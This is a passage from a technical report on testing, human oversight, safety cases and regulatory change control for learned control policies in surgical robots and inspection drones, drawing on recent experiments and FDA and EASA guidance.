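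No reinforcement learning policy appears to have operated autonomously on a patient. Shahid and colleagues searched nine databases for work published up to March 2026 and found no such report. The newer imitation learning experiments did not involve patients either. Lu and colleagues used data from human operations for training, but their robot cut only artificial bone.

The phantom experiment shows one way a policy can fail when tissue moves. Many current policies calculate a batch of actions from one image and execute all of them before taking another. If the tissue slips in the meantime, the instrument still follows the original plan. Su and colleagues calculate each batch twice, with slightly different random starting values. The policy stops at the first step where the two versions diverge and takes a new image. Success rose from 55% to 80% with tissue, but only from 55% to 60% with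 the needle, which is one more success in 20 trials.

### Eight gallbladders without a failure

SRT-H performs the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal with two learned policies. One generates an instruction in words from the scene, such as to move the left gripper closer, and the other turns that instruction into movements.

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) reports about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. Some began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, so the policy could learn to recover. In tests, the robot corrected itself after aiming a clip at two tubes instead of one. It also worked when researchers added red dye to imitate blood, which it had not seen in training.

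Recovery from mistakes is important in a long procedure. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset that closely matches this work, divides the clipping and cutting stage into 17 tasks. If a robot completed each task 99% of the time and could not recover, it would complete all 17 only 84% of the time.

The policy completed the stage on all eight test gallbladders without human help. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of eight successes is (1 − *p*)⁸. Setting this to 5% gives

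*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

A failure rate as high as about 31% is therefore compatible with the result at 95% confidence. (The rule of three gives 37.5%, but it is too rough for so few trials.) The eight organs also had no blood flow and did not move with breathing.

### Appendectomies in four live rabbits

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported a test of a learned policy in living rabbits. Surgeons first operated on four rabbits using ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with small motion sensors. The policy learned from these recordings and then operated on four other rabbits, using two robot arms.

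The team chose the policy's design in a simulator, giving each of the 31 candidates 16 attempts. They counted an attempt as unsafe if the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the point where it entered the body. By this measure, 19% of the chosen design's attempts were unsafe. A design that hardly moved would have been safer, so the team also required candidates to lift the appendix and close the instrument's jaws on it. The same experiments showed that testing on recordings can miss safety problems. As the team let training change more of the image-processing network, the policy's error on recorded demonstrations fell, but the share of unsafe simulated attempts rose from 6% to 69%.

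The chosen design then ran for about 18 minutes on real robot arms with a dead rabbit and never strayed more than 0.23 mm, so the simulator had overestimated this hazard. A separate network meant to recognise the stage of the operation failed on the same equipment, typically jumping to the final stage within about 11 seconds. During the live operations, the surgeon therefore pressed a key to indicate the stage.

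Before those operations, the retrained policy had to pass checks against limits the team had set in advance. For example, on recordings kept out of training, it could wrongly switch on the electric current in no more than 5% of cases, and it did so in 1.9%. The robot also blocked the current unless five conditions were met, including closed jaws on the cutting instrument and permission from the operator.

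The policy completed the operation in three rabbits, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds each time. The shaft never strayed more than 0.84 mm, and the abort limit was 5 mm. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position and a conventional safety program stopped it before the policy could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 75%. Excluding the fourth rabbit, on which the policy never acted, would lower this only to 63%, and a patient would need the whole system to work anyway. In two of the three successful operations, only four of the six measurements at hand-over were within the range of the demonstrations. If that range had been a strict operating limit, the robot should not have started in either case.

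### From the flight computer to the air

Drone developers usually begin with software-in-the-loop tests, in which the actual control program flies a simulated aircraft. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the program runs on the real flight computer and receives simulated sensor readings, which can reveal missed deadlines and faulty connections. The first flights take place on a tether or inside a net, and later ones in areas segregated from other aircraft and uninvolved people.

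The Cessna Citation tests followed a similar sequence. Konatala and colleagues tested their controller in two kinds of simulation and then on the real aircraft on the ground. They had also planned hardware-in-the-loop simulation, but could not connect the aircraft model to the flight software. The flights took place between November 2022 and December 2023 at 2,000 m or higher, with pilots on board. A certified experimental system passed the controller's commands to the control surfaces.

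This controller learns in flight instead of running a frozen policy. As Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, it began each trial with no information about the aircraft. It spent about 20 seconds learning how the aircraft responded to the control surfaces, then learned to follow commands for either pitch or roll. The team erased what the controller had learned after every trial. The flights therefore provide evidence about a learning method, but the authority in example B needs evidence about one fixed set of weights.

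Of the 36 trials, 29 met the team's expectations. Five of the seven failures came in the first ten trials, when the controller learned in separate phases and then stopped learning. In one of these failures, the controller had learned the aircraft's response backwards and gave inverted commands. After the team switched to continuous learning, 24 of 26 trials succeeded. The other two failed when the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them during the trial.

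Konatala and colleagues found that the aircraft's responses in flight looked similar to those in simulation, but they compared the curves by eye, without a numerical tolerance. They also left four of their 15 requirements untested, including performance in turbulence and after an engine failure. The missing engine-failure test is important because the controller's main purpose is to recover from faults.

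### What drone racing adds

Drone racing provides better evidence about transferring policies from simulation. In 2023, an autonomous drone beat human champions for the first time. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained in a simulator flew real drones in races without further training. The developers had used real flight data to improve the simulator. Indoors, 42 cameras around the arena measured the drones' positions up to 400 times a second, so the policies didn't have to navigate using onboard images.

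Vision makes the transfer harder. *SkyDreamer* (2025) compares four earlier projects in which policies learned to race from images. In three of them, the real drone flew using computer-generated images based on its measured position, and only one used the real camera. Engineers also call tests with computer-generated images hardware in the loop, so a reviewer should ask which parts of a test were real.

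In April 2025, drones raced without outside help at a competition in Abu Dhabi. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and had to fly through gates 1.5 m wide at speeds that could exceed 100 km/h, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). *MonoRace* (2026) describes the winning system, which also beat human champions.

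These races show that learned controllers can work at speeds far above the 10 m/s in example B. But the gates were identical and easy to recognise, while a power line is thin and hard to see. The races also rewarded speed, and a team that crashed lost only a drone. *On Your Own* (2025) still lists safety and better transfer from simulation among the sport's open problems.

### Passing from one stage to the next

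Regulators have not published thresholds that a learned policy must meet to move through these stages. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, includes standard evaluation methods in a list of what the field still lacks. The developer therefore has to propose criteria and agree on them with the regulator or ethics board before each stage. The figures below are illustrative.

| Stage for example A | Evidence needed to continue | Reason to stop |
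|---|---|---|
| Simulator | All requirements met, and the credibility plan completed | Any failed requirement |
| Bench | 100 operations on phantoms, and 30,000 dangerous commands blocked by the limiter, some with smoke | The limiter fails once |
| Tissue outside the body | 60 operations on organs from different animals, with no vessel contact | Any vessel contact |
| Live animals | 20 operations with breathing and bleeding, and a week of observation | Any vessel injury or unexplained movement |
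| First patients | 20 patients, treated one at a time | A serious injury, or a third takeover by the surgeon for safety reasons |
| Larger trial | Results no worse than ordinary retraction, by a margin agreed in advance | A limit set by an independent monitoring committee |

Twenty live-animal operations without an injury would show only that the injury rate is below about 14%. The main purpose of this stage is to discover causes of failure that could not occur in earlier stages, so a few varied operations are more useful than many similar ones, and they require fewer animals.

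The developer can calculate in advance how well a stopping rule works. Suppose a takeover rate of 5% is acceptable and 30% is not. Stopping at the third takeover among the first 20 patients would halt an acceptable policy about 8% of the time and an unacceptable one about 96% of the time. One serious injury is enough reason to stop while the team investigates.

| Stage for example B | Evidence needed to continue | Reason to stop |
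|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | All requirements met in simulated wind, with late and lost messages | Any failed requirement |
| Hardware in the loop | 100 hours on the real flight computers without a missed deadline | A missed deadline or an unexplained restart |
| Tether or net | Every recovery function works, first with one drone and then with six | The tether or net prevents an accident |
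| Segregated flight | 300 hours beside a dummy line, in winds up to the 8 m/s limit | A loss of control |
| First inspections | A gradual increase from one drone to six | Any abnormal drone |

After stopping, the team looks for the cause. If the remedy is retraining, the new policy should go back to the simulator.

### From a demonstration to an approval

A successful demonstration shows that a system can perform a task at least once, under conditions its developers chose. A regulator needs to know how often a particular version will fail when ordinary users operate it throughout its operating range. Few surgical studies have begun to address this. Shahid and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or an evaluation aligned with regulation.

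Permission to test a controller doesn't show that it is safe on its own either. The Citation could fly safely with an unproven controller because it had pilots, altitude and a certified system between the controller and the control surfaces. Those precautions justified the experiment, but a product that relied on them would need to include them in its approved design. The same applies to the surgeon who pressed a key to tell the robot which stage the operation had reached.

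Yee and colleagues concluded from the rabbit experiment that a policy for live tissue needs demonstrations on live tissue, so a version for people would probably need recordings from human operations. Surgeons could collect these during normal work, since the motion sensors fit on ordinary instruments. But training on the recordings would produce a policy with different weights, so the rabbit results would support the method but wouldn't show that the new policy is safe.

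## Keeping a person able to intervene

People stood ready to take over in both the rabbit operations and the Citation flights. A commercial product can rely on a person too, but only if the developer shows that the person will notice a problem, understand it and act before it causes harm.

### What the rules require

| Document | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1, electrical medical equipment | An emergency stop counts as protection only if the operator is near enough and quick enough to prevent the harm. The stop must not create a new hazard | Consensus standard |
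| IEC 62366-1, usability of medical devices | The manufacturer works out how users could make mistakes, designs the controls to prevent them and tests the final design with users | Consensus standard |
| FDA guidance on human factors | Which evidence about users belongs in a submission | Final, not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and bring it to a safe stop | Binding on example A from August 2028 |
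| Regulation (EU) 2019/947 | The remote pilot must avoid crewed aircraft and end any flight that may endanger people or property | Binding on example B |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Timely warnings, a chance to veto decisions, and training for when the system leaves its operating limits | Advice |

The FDA's newest guidance on this subject took effect on 1 August 2026. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, Fiala and Maiorana (2026) explain that the manufacturer lists every user task, the possible mistakes and the resulting harm. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. In example A, "stop the policy when it pulls the wrong way" is a critical task.

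The guidance then sorts submissions into three categories. Category 1 needs only a short summary, category 2 needs a reasoned case for not submitting new user tests, and category 3 needs a full report that includes those tests. Example A would almost certainly be in category 3, because it has critical tasks and an unfamiliar way of sharing control. The category affects only what the manufacturer submits, and Fiala and Maiorana confirm that it does not lower the standard of testing.

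One of the FDA's examples of category 1 is a better algorithm for software that detects lesions in the gut, with no change to what the user sees or does. If retraining a retraction policy changes how the robot moves, the developer should test it with users again, even if the update otherwise resembles the FDA's example, because surgeons may no longer recognise the early signs of a mistake.

For drones, EASA's example of level 3A is one person on the ground managing several aircraft. At this level, the person has no permanent oversight and overrides the system only when needed. Example B therefore appears to be at level 3A, for which only draft guidance exists so far. In the meantime, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?"

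### Can a person respond in time?

The quarter-second reaction time in the introduction to the two examples applies to a person already watching for one signal. A surgeon who is dissecting must first notice the other instrument, then decide that its movement is wrong and reach the stop control. Suppose this takes 1.5 seconds.

At 20 mm/s, the tip travels 30 mm in that time, and another 3 mm while the arm stops. If the vessel is 5 mm away, the highest speed at which the surgeon could prevent contact is

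5 mm / (1.5 s + 0.15 s) ≈ 3 mm/s.

Moving tissue 30 mm would then take ten seconds instead of one and a half. Even this speed is safe only if the vessel stays still. Breathing can move the vessel at up to 5 mm/s, or 7.5 mm during the surgeon's response, so it could reach even a stationary tip. Force is just as difficult to supervise, because 30 mm of extra stretch adds 6 N, twice what the tissue can bear.

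In example B, a 1.5-second response changes the distance a drone needs from the wires to

*d* = 2*v* + *v*²/8 + 2.

With 8 m of room, the drone could approach at no more than 2.6 m/s. If the pilot is busy with another drone and needs ten seconds to intervene, the limit falls below 0.6 m/s.

The next table shows how long a person has to respond once the machine's own stopping time is subtracted. The situations are illustrative.

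| Situation | Time left for a person | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The tip is 5 mm from the vessel and approaching at 20 mm/s | 0.1 s | Automatic limit |
| The pull is at 2 N and rising at full speed | 0.1 s | Automatic limit |
| Held tissue slowly loses its blood supply | Minutes | Surgeon, with a timer as a reminder |
| A drone is 8 m from the wires and approaching at 5 m/s | Less than 0.1 s | Automatic limit |
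| A helicopter appears 2 km away, closing at 50 m/s, and descending takes 10 s | 30 s | Automatic descent, which the pilot can start earlier |
| The wind rises towards the limit over ten minutes | Minutes | Pilot, with an alarm and an automatic landing at the limit |

Supervision therefore cannot be the main safeguard against vessel contact, excessive force or hitting the wires. Those hazards need automatic limits, like the filters and monitors described earlier. A person is more useful against slow hazards and problems the machine has no sensor for, such as an operation that the surgeon realises needs a different approach.

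### Why supervisors miss failures

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to about 45%.

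Supervisors can also stop checking. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers fly a simulator by hand and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, but about 82% when it varied. People who had nothing else to do detected failures well. The surgeon in example A is in the worse position of having another task, because the policy is meant to let the surgeon concentrate on dissecting.

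More reliable policies make it harder to keep a person able to intervene. If the policy gives a dangerous command in one operation out of 1,000, a surgeon who performs 200 operations a year will encounter one about every five years. The surgeon gets little practice at recognising such commands and has good reason to expect the next operation to go well.

Loss of situational awareness means losing track of what the machine is doing or of its surroundings. The Melbourne pilot, who did not know that the screen showed the wind speed, is a real example. More information would have helped only if it had attracted the pilot's attention.

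Skills can also fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

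Flying skills show a more mixed pattern. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their handling of the controls was still mostly good, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. This suggests that surgeons in example A need to practise judging when and how to take over, as well as retracting by hand. *At the cutting edge*, a paper on autonomous surgery, also calls for training in takeover procedures and plans for converting to manual or open surgery.

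These experiments give good reason to expect missed failures in example A, but they cannot be used to estimate the rate because none of them involved a surgeon supervising a learned retraction policy.

### Testing the person and the machine together

IEC 62366-1 calls for two kinds of user test. Formative tests during design are meant to find problems while they are easy to fix. A summative test then checks whether users can operate the final design safely.

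The developer of example A should test surgeons while they dissect, because a surgeon who only has to watch the retractor will respond unrealistically fast. The test should include faults at unexpected times, after enough normal operation for the surgeon to start trusting the policy. Useful measurements include how many faults the surgeon notices, how long the surgeon takes to respond and whether the response makes the situation worse.

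The FDA's 2016 general human factors guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. This is enough to find common design problems but not to show that a mistake is rare. If one user in ten would press the wrong control, a test with 15 people has a 21% chance of missing it. A test in which none of the 15 makes a mistake is still consistent with an error rate of about 18%.

The average response time is also a poor basis for a safety margin. If most surgeons respond in 1.5 seconds but one in twenty takes 4 seconds, the safe speed in the earlier calculation falls from 3 mm/s to 1.2 mm/s for those slower surgeons.

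After a modification, the manufacturer can submit a written justification instead of repeating the tests if the existing safeguards still work, but should support it with objective evidence, according to *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026). For a safeguard that depends on a person's response, that evidence would probably have to include response times.

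### How many drones can one pilot supervise?

A simple estimate comes from Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who proposed a measure called fan-out in 2003. If a drone can work unattended for a time *NT* and then needs attention for a time *IT*, one person can manage about

*N* = 1 + *NT*/*IT*

drones. Suppose each drone in example B can fly for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's time. The formula gives five drones, one fewer than the team has.

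That figure assumes the pilot is busy every second. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found in a 2007 simulation of missile control that performance declined once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. Each drone in the example occupies the pilot for 20% of the time, so the pilot could supervise only three. To supervise six, the pilot would need drones that can fly unattended for almost two minutes.

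One person can supervise a much larger team if they give only general instructions. Julie Adams and colleagues studied a US military field exercise in which one commander supervised a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots by assigning missions to groups of them. The commander's estimated workload sometimes exceeded the threshold for overload. The study did not assess whether one person could have prevented a collision.

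Averages also hide simultaneous problems. Suppose each of the six drones raises an alert once an hour and the pilot needs two minutes to handle each one. If the alerts are independent, the chance that another drone raises one during those two minutes is about 15%. If one gust triggers alerts on all six at once, the last drone waits ten minutes for help.

The operator can therefore reasonably justify six drones per pilot only if each drone avoids the wires and the other drones, and can reach a safe place, without the pilot's help. The trials should include a fault that affects all six drones at once, because a pilot who copes well with one abnormal drone may not cope with six.

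### Designing the handover

A handover transfers control from the policy to a person, and the warning has to come early enough for a slow responder. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulated automated car in 2017 and found that, when there was no emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a request. Surgeons and drone pilots use different controls, but developers should expect their response times to vary similarly widely and should measure them.

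The message also has to be short. EASA advises concise explanations when time is critical, and considers real-time explanations unhelpful in some urgent situations. In example A, "View blocked, holding tissue" is more useful than an explanation of why the vision system's confidence dropped. When there is more time, EASA recommends informing the user before an action that affects the operation, partly to avoid startling them. For example, the robot could announce a large change of position before starting it.

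EASA also recommends choosing the form of a message to suit what the user is already doing. It suggests voice when the user is physically occupied, and visual or touch signals when the user has a lot to listen to. A surgeon is watching the video, so a mark beside the instrument in that image and a distinctive sound will probably work better together than a message on another screen. The drone pilot first needs to know which drone requires action and how much time is left.

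The developer must also decide what happens if nobody responds. The sequence below is illustrative.

| Time after the problem | Example A: smoke hides the vessel | Example B: a drone loses its satellite position |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The tip stops advancing, the arm holds the tissue with a gentle force, and an alert appears | The drone brakes and hovers using its camera and motion sensors, and an alert appears |
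| 5 seconds | A louder alert also notifies the assistant beside the patient | The alert moves to the top of the pilot's list |
| 20 seconds | The arm keeps holding, and the policy cannot resume without the surgeon's permission | The drone starts towards a landing place chosen before the flight, if it can still navigate safely |
| When a person takes over | The arm moves only after the surgeon's control matches its present position and force | The system confirms which drone the pilot now controls |

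Stopping is not always safe. For the reasons given in the hazard analysis, the arm in example A must not freeze or let go of the tissue. It has to stop advancing but still give way, without using the camera.

If the motors of a 4 kg drone are cut 30 m above people, it falls and hits with almost 1,200 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance, about six times its kinetic energy at full cruising speed. Flying on for a few seconds to reach an empty field may be safer. Hovering until the pilot responds uses up the battery. The operator has to map suitable landing places beforehand and keep enough charge to reach one.

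The display must also show which tasks the person is doing and which the machine is doing. EASA warns of errors of omission, in which a person wrongly believes the machine will perform a task. In example A, the surgeon might let go of the controls before the policy has started holding the tissue. Having both the surgeon and the system explicitly confirm the handover prevents this.

### The dispute over human oversight

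Many patients and clinicians want a person in charge, however capable the machine is. In interviews for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. They valued the surgeon's medical knowledge and ability to adapt, and wanted to know whether the surgeon or the robot was performing each part of the operation. A gynaecologist interviewed for *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* said, "Physician supervision should always remain active." An engineer in the same study gave more weight to safety algorithms and real-time feedback.

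Supporters of close control also base their case on responsibility. A surgeon can understand what is at stake for a particular patient, refuse to continue and answer for the decision afterwards. They argue that a person should approve each significant step, because someone who only watches has already given up part of the decision.

Critics reply that a person can be formally responsible for oversight without having any real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can also make flawed systems seem acceptable, because people often cannot provide the oversight that the rules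 assume.

In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The board blamed the driver's inattention and Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and failure to address their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

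Approving every step is also only a partial solution. If the policy in example A repositions the tissue 20 times and each approval takes two seconds, the surgeon spends 40 seconds of a short retraction on approvals. EASA expects slips (unintended actions) to matter more as people have to acknowledge and approve more of a system's activities. For example, a surgeon who has approved 19 good movements may approve the twentieth without checking it.

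Critics of relying on the surgeon to intervene have the stronger case for fast hazards, because nobody can prevent vessel contact with a tenth of a second to respond. Naming the surgeon as the safeguard against such hazards would only determine who gets the blame. For decisions such as whether to start, where to retract and when to abandon the policy, supporters have the stronger case because the surgeon has the time and relevant knowledge. The developer should assign each hazard to the machine or the person according to whether the person has enough time and knowledge to respond, and claim the person as a safeguard only where user tests support it. The robot should also record when each alert appeared and who had control, so that investigators can check whether the surgeon had a real chance to intervene.

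## Building the safety case and controlling later changes

By this stage the developer of example A has a list of hazards and results from simulated operations, bench tests and user tests. A safety case combines these in one argument. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment.

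The FDA does not require a safety case for surgical robots, although it recommended one for infusion pumps in 2014. SORA's safety portfolio has a similar purpose in example B.

### A compact case for example A

| Part | What it is | Example A, with illustrative figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement to prove | Version 1.1, with its limiter, causes at most one serious vessel injury per 10,000 operations |
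| Context | The conditions in which the claim holds | Adults with no earlier surgery in the area, one camera model, a tip speed of up to 20 mm/s and a supervising surgeon |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | Even if the policy sends the tip towards the vessel in every operation, the limiter fails once in 10,000 times, and one contact in ten tears the vessel |
| Evidence | Test results and analyses | 30,000 dangerous commands blocked on the bench, 4 tears in 100 contacts with animal vessels, and 6,000 simulated operations without a forbidden command |
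| Counter-evidence | Anything that weakens the claim | Smoke can hide the vessel from the policy and the limiter at once |

The argument gives one injury per 100,000 operations, which leaves nine-tenths of the target for anything it omits. Its weakest link is still the camera that the policy and the limiter probably share. Suppose a vision error defeats both and causes contact in a fraction *s* of operations. The injury rate is then

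0.00001 + 0.1*s*,

which stays within the target of 0.0001 only if *s* is below 0.0009, or about one operation in 1,100. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 3,300 operations without such a contact, in realistic smoke and bleeding. The plan for example A included only 20 live-animal operations and 20 first patients before the larger trial.

The developer therefore can't support the claim yet. It could add a second way of finding the vessel, such as an ultrasound probe that detects blood flow, or make a weaker claim for the first release. A reviewer should ask:

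- Which versions of the policy, limiter and camera produced each result?
- How did the testers measure the true distance to the vessel, if not with the robot's own camera?
- What result would have made the developer abandon the claim?
- Who will check each assumption once the robot is on sale?

The counter-evidence row is there because people arguing that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them. Nancy Leveson, who devised STPA, made this objection to safety cases in 2011. A British inquiry reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about a Nimrod patrol aircraft that had caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but its writers assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left many hazards unresolved.

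### How SACE organises the argument

SACE comes from the University of York, like AMLAS, but covers the whole autonomous system. It has eight stages.

| Stage | Example A |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The patients, tissue, equipment and situations the robot will meet |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The policy decides to pull further when the tissue is attached to the vessel |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The tip stops approaching at 6 mm, and the arm stops pulling at 2.4 N |
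| 4. Safety requirements | How much delay and error the camera, computer and arm may each contribute |
| 5. Design | Why a separate limiter enforces the 6 mm rule |
| 6. Hazardous failures | New dangers from the design, such as a limiter that freezes the arm while the tissue is tight |
| 7. Operation outside the limits | The robot recognises smoke, holds the tissue gently and hands over |
| 8. Verification | A test or analysis for each requirement |

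The top claim of the safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. Hawkins and colleagues divide this claim into safety inside the operating context and safety outside it, so a developer can't exclude smoke from the argument by declaring it outside that context. The argument about requirements, design and failures repeats at each level of detail, from the whole robot to its subsystems. At several points the developer must also justify confidence in the argument's inputs, for instance by showing that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough.

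Describing the operating context at the right level of detail is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose context includes "walls" but not what they are made of. Some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall, so the robot could hit one while operating within its stated limits. "Soft tissue" in example A could similarly leave out a detail that affects safety.

SACE assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", so it offers no way to decide whether one injury in 10,000 operations is acceptable. It also doesn't cover safety management after deployment or the extra risks of several systems working together, so example B needs a separate argument about its team. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, York's newer BIG argument combines SACE and AMLAS with an ethics framework.

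### How such arguments fail

Every result in a safety case needs the version number of the component tested, because a case can look complete while relying on evidence about an earlier version. If the developer retrains the policy after the simulated operations, those results apply to the old policy. The bench tests of the limiter remain valid if the limiter has not changed.

The operating limits can also be wider than the range of conditions tested. For example, the claim might cover all adults when the 40 patients whose scans were used to build the simulator all weighed less than 90 kg. The developer then has to include heavier patients in the tests or exclude them from the claim.

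A third problem is that controls can share a cause of failure, as with the camera in example A. SACE calls for analysts to look for common causes throughout development, because each new design decision can introduce one.

An assumption may also stop being true after approval. The 6 mm margin assumes an image no more than 0.2 seconds old. If a hospital connects a video recorder that delays the picture by 0.1 seconds before the robot's computer timestamps it, the vessel can move another 0.5 mm during the delay, which raises the required margin from 5.75 to 6.25 mm. No alarm sounds, because the robot measures the image's age from the timestamp, which misses the recorder's delay.

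### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes that the FDA authorized in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of such a plan, and the current version, from August 2025, keeps them. Both versions are non-binding and apply to AI-enabled devices. MedTech Dive reported that the agency made finalizing its guidance on such plans for medical devices a priority for 2026.

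| Part | What the FDA recommends | Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A few specific changes, how often they will happen, whether software makes them automatically and whether every device gets the same version | Retrain the policy once a year on more anatomies, with the same speed, force limits and limiter. Every robot gets the same version |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing against limits set in advance and updating the devices | 6,000 new simulated operations without a forbidden command, repeated force tests, a user test and a release note |
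| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and together, and how the tests address them | The new version may hold unusual tissue better but let ordinary tissue slip |

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one. If each update is compared only with the previous version and may be one percentage point worse, the fifth update can be five points worse than the device the FDA reviewed. For software that drives hardware, the tests should also cover its effect on the hardware.

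The plan should require the developer to record any failure it can't resolve and not release the version that failed. The developer may repeat the test if the cause turns out to be unrelated to the plan, but it may not change the method to get a pass. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission.

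### Which changes to a control policy could qualify

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its stated indications. The FDA lists three types of change that may qualify: improvements in measured performance, new or additional inputs, and certain changes in use, such as better performance in a group of patients the device already covers. The right-hand column of the table below is a judgement based on those criteria.

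| Change to example A | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the vision system to find vessels more accurately | Probably |
| Accept a second camera that meets a stated specification | Probably |
| Retrain the movement policy, with every external limit unchanged | Possibly, but the developer should ask first |
| Raise the top speed from 20 to 30 mm/s | Unlikely, because the required margin grows from 5.75 to 7.25 mm |
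| Use the robot in children | No, because the intended use covers adults |

Moon Surgical's Maestro, a surgical robot that moves the camera, already has such a plan. The agency cleared an updated version in June 2025. According to FDA (2025), the company may retrain the instrument detector to recognise known instrument types more accurately and across more brands, and may add a new type, cautery hooks, which cut or seal tissue with heat. New versions must pass tests equivalent to those used for the old ones, and a company employee installs them.

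The plan lists no changes to how the arms move, so it is a precedent for retraining what a robot recognises but only a weak one for retraining a policy that controls how it pulls on tissue. FDA records show no such plan for several other recent robots: a da Vinci model cleared in January 2026, the multi-arm Versius Plus, and the orthopaedic robot TMINI.

### Changes in Europe and in aviation

Under the MDR, the notified body must approve any change that could affect an approved device's safety, performance or conditions of use. Under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned and the notified body assessed at the start is not a "substantial modification", so it needs no new assessment under that Act. The change may still need approval under the MDR, though the Commission's proposed revision would add change control plans to the MDR too.

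For certified aircraft, changes are either minor or major, and major ones generally need the authority's approval. Example B has no design certificate, but its European operator must apply for an updated authorisation if the operation or its listed mitigations change significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the policy for the same flights would count as a significant change. The operator should ask the authority to state in the authorisation which policy versions it covers, much as the American light-show waivers do for control software.

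Neither aviation route has an established equivalent of the FDA's plan for a retrained policy. An operator could propose one, with the tests and pass marks agreed in advance, but the authority would not have to accept it.

### Learning in service

Changes from continual learning are the hardest to control because a robot may treat its next patient with a policy that nobody has tested. If 100 robots learn separately and each updates its policy weekly, they produce 5,200 versions a year.

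An automatic test could check each version in a simulator, but with so many versions, some bad ones would pass by chance. A version that gives forbidden commands in two of every 1,000 operations, twice the limit for example A, has a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 operations without giving one. If all 5,200 versions were that bad, about 13 would pass.

Learning from local experience can also make a policy worse at rare tasks. If very stiff tissue occurs in one operation in 200, a robot that performs 300 operations a year encounters it once or twice. Hundreds of ordinary operations keep changing the weights, and the policy may lose what it learned about stiff tissue during pre-approval training.

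There are several proposals for allowing such learning within bounds:

- **Guardrails in the plan.** The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers define the range within which the updates must stay. It advises discussing them with the agency first.
- **Shadow deployment.** A new version runs during real operations without controlling anything. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI includes this among its possible forms of clinical testing, according to Arnold & Porter. It is less informative for a control policy, because the shadow version never meets the states that its own movements would have caused.
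- **Learning only among safe choices.** The safety proof of Tsai and colleagues covers any choice among their certified controllers. It would still hold if the policy kept learning which one to prefer, though only under the same assumptions.
- **More monitoring in exchange for less certainty.** The same discussion paper asks whether the FDA could accept greater uncertainty before approval if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. It is not even draft guidance, and it concerns generative AI.

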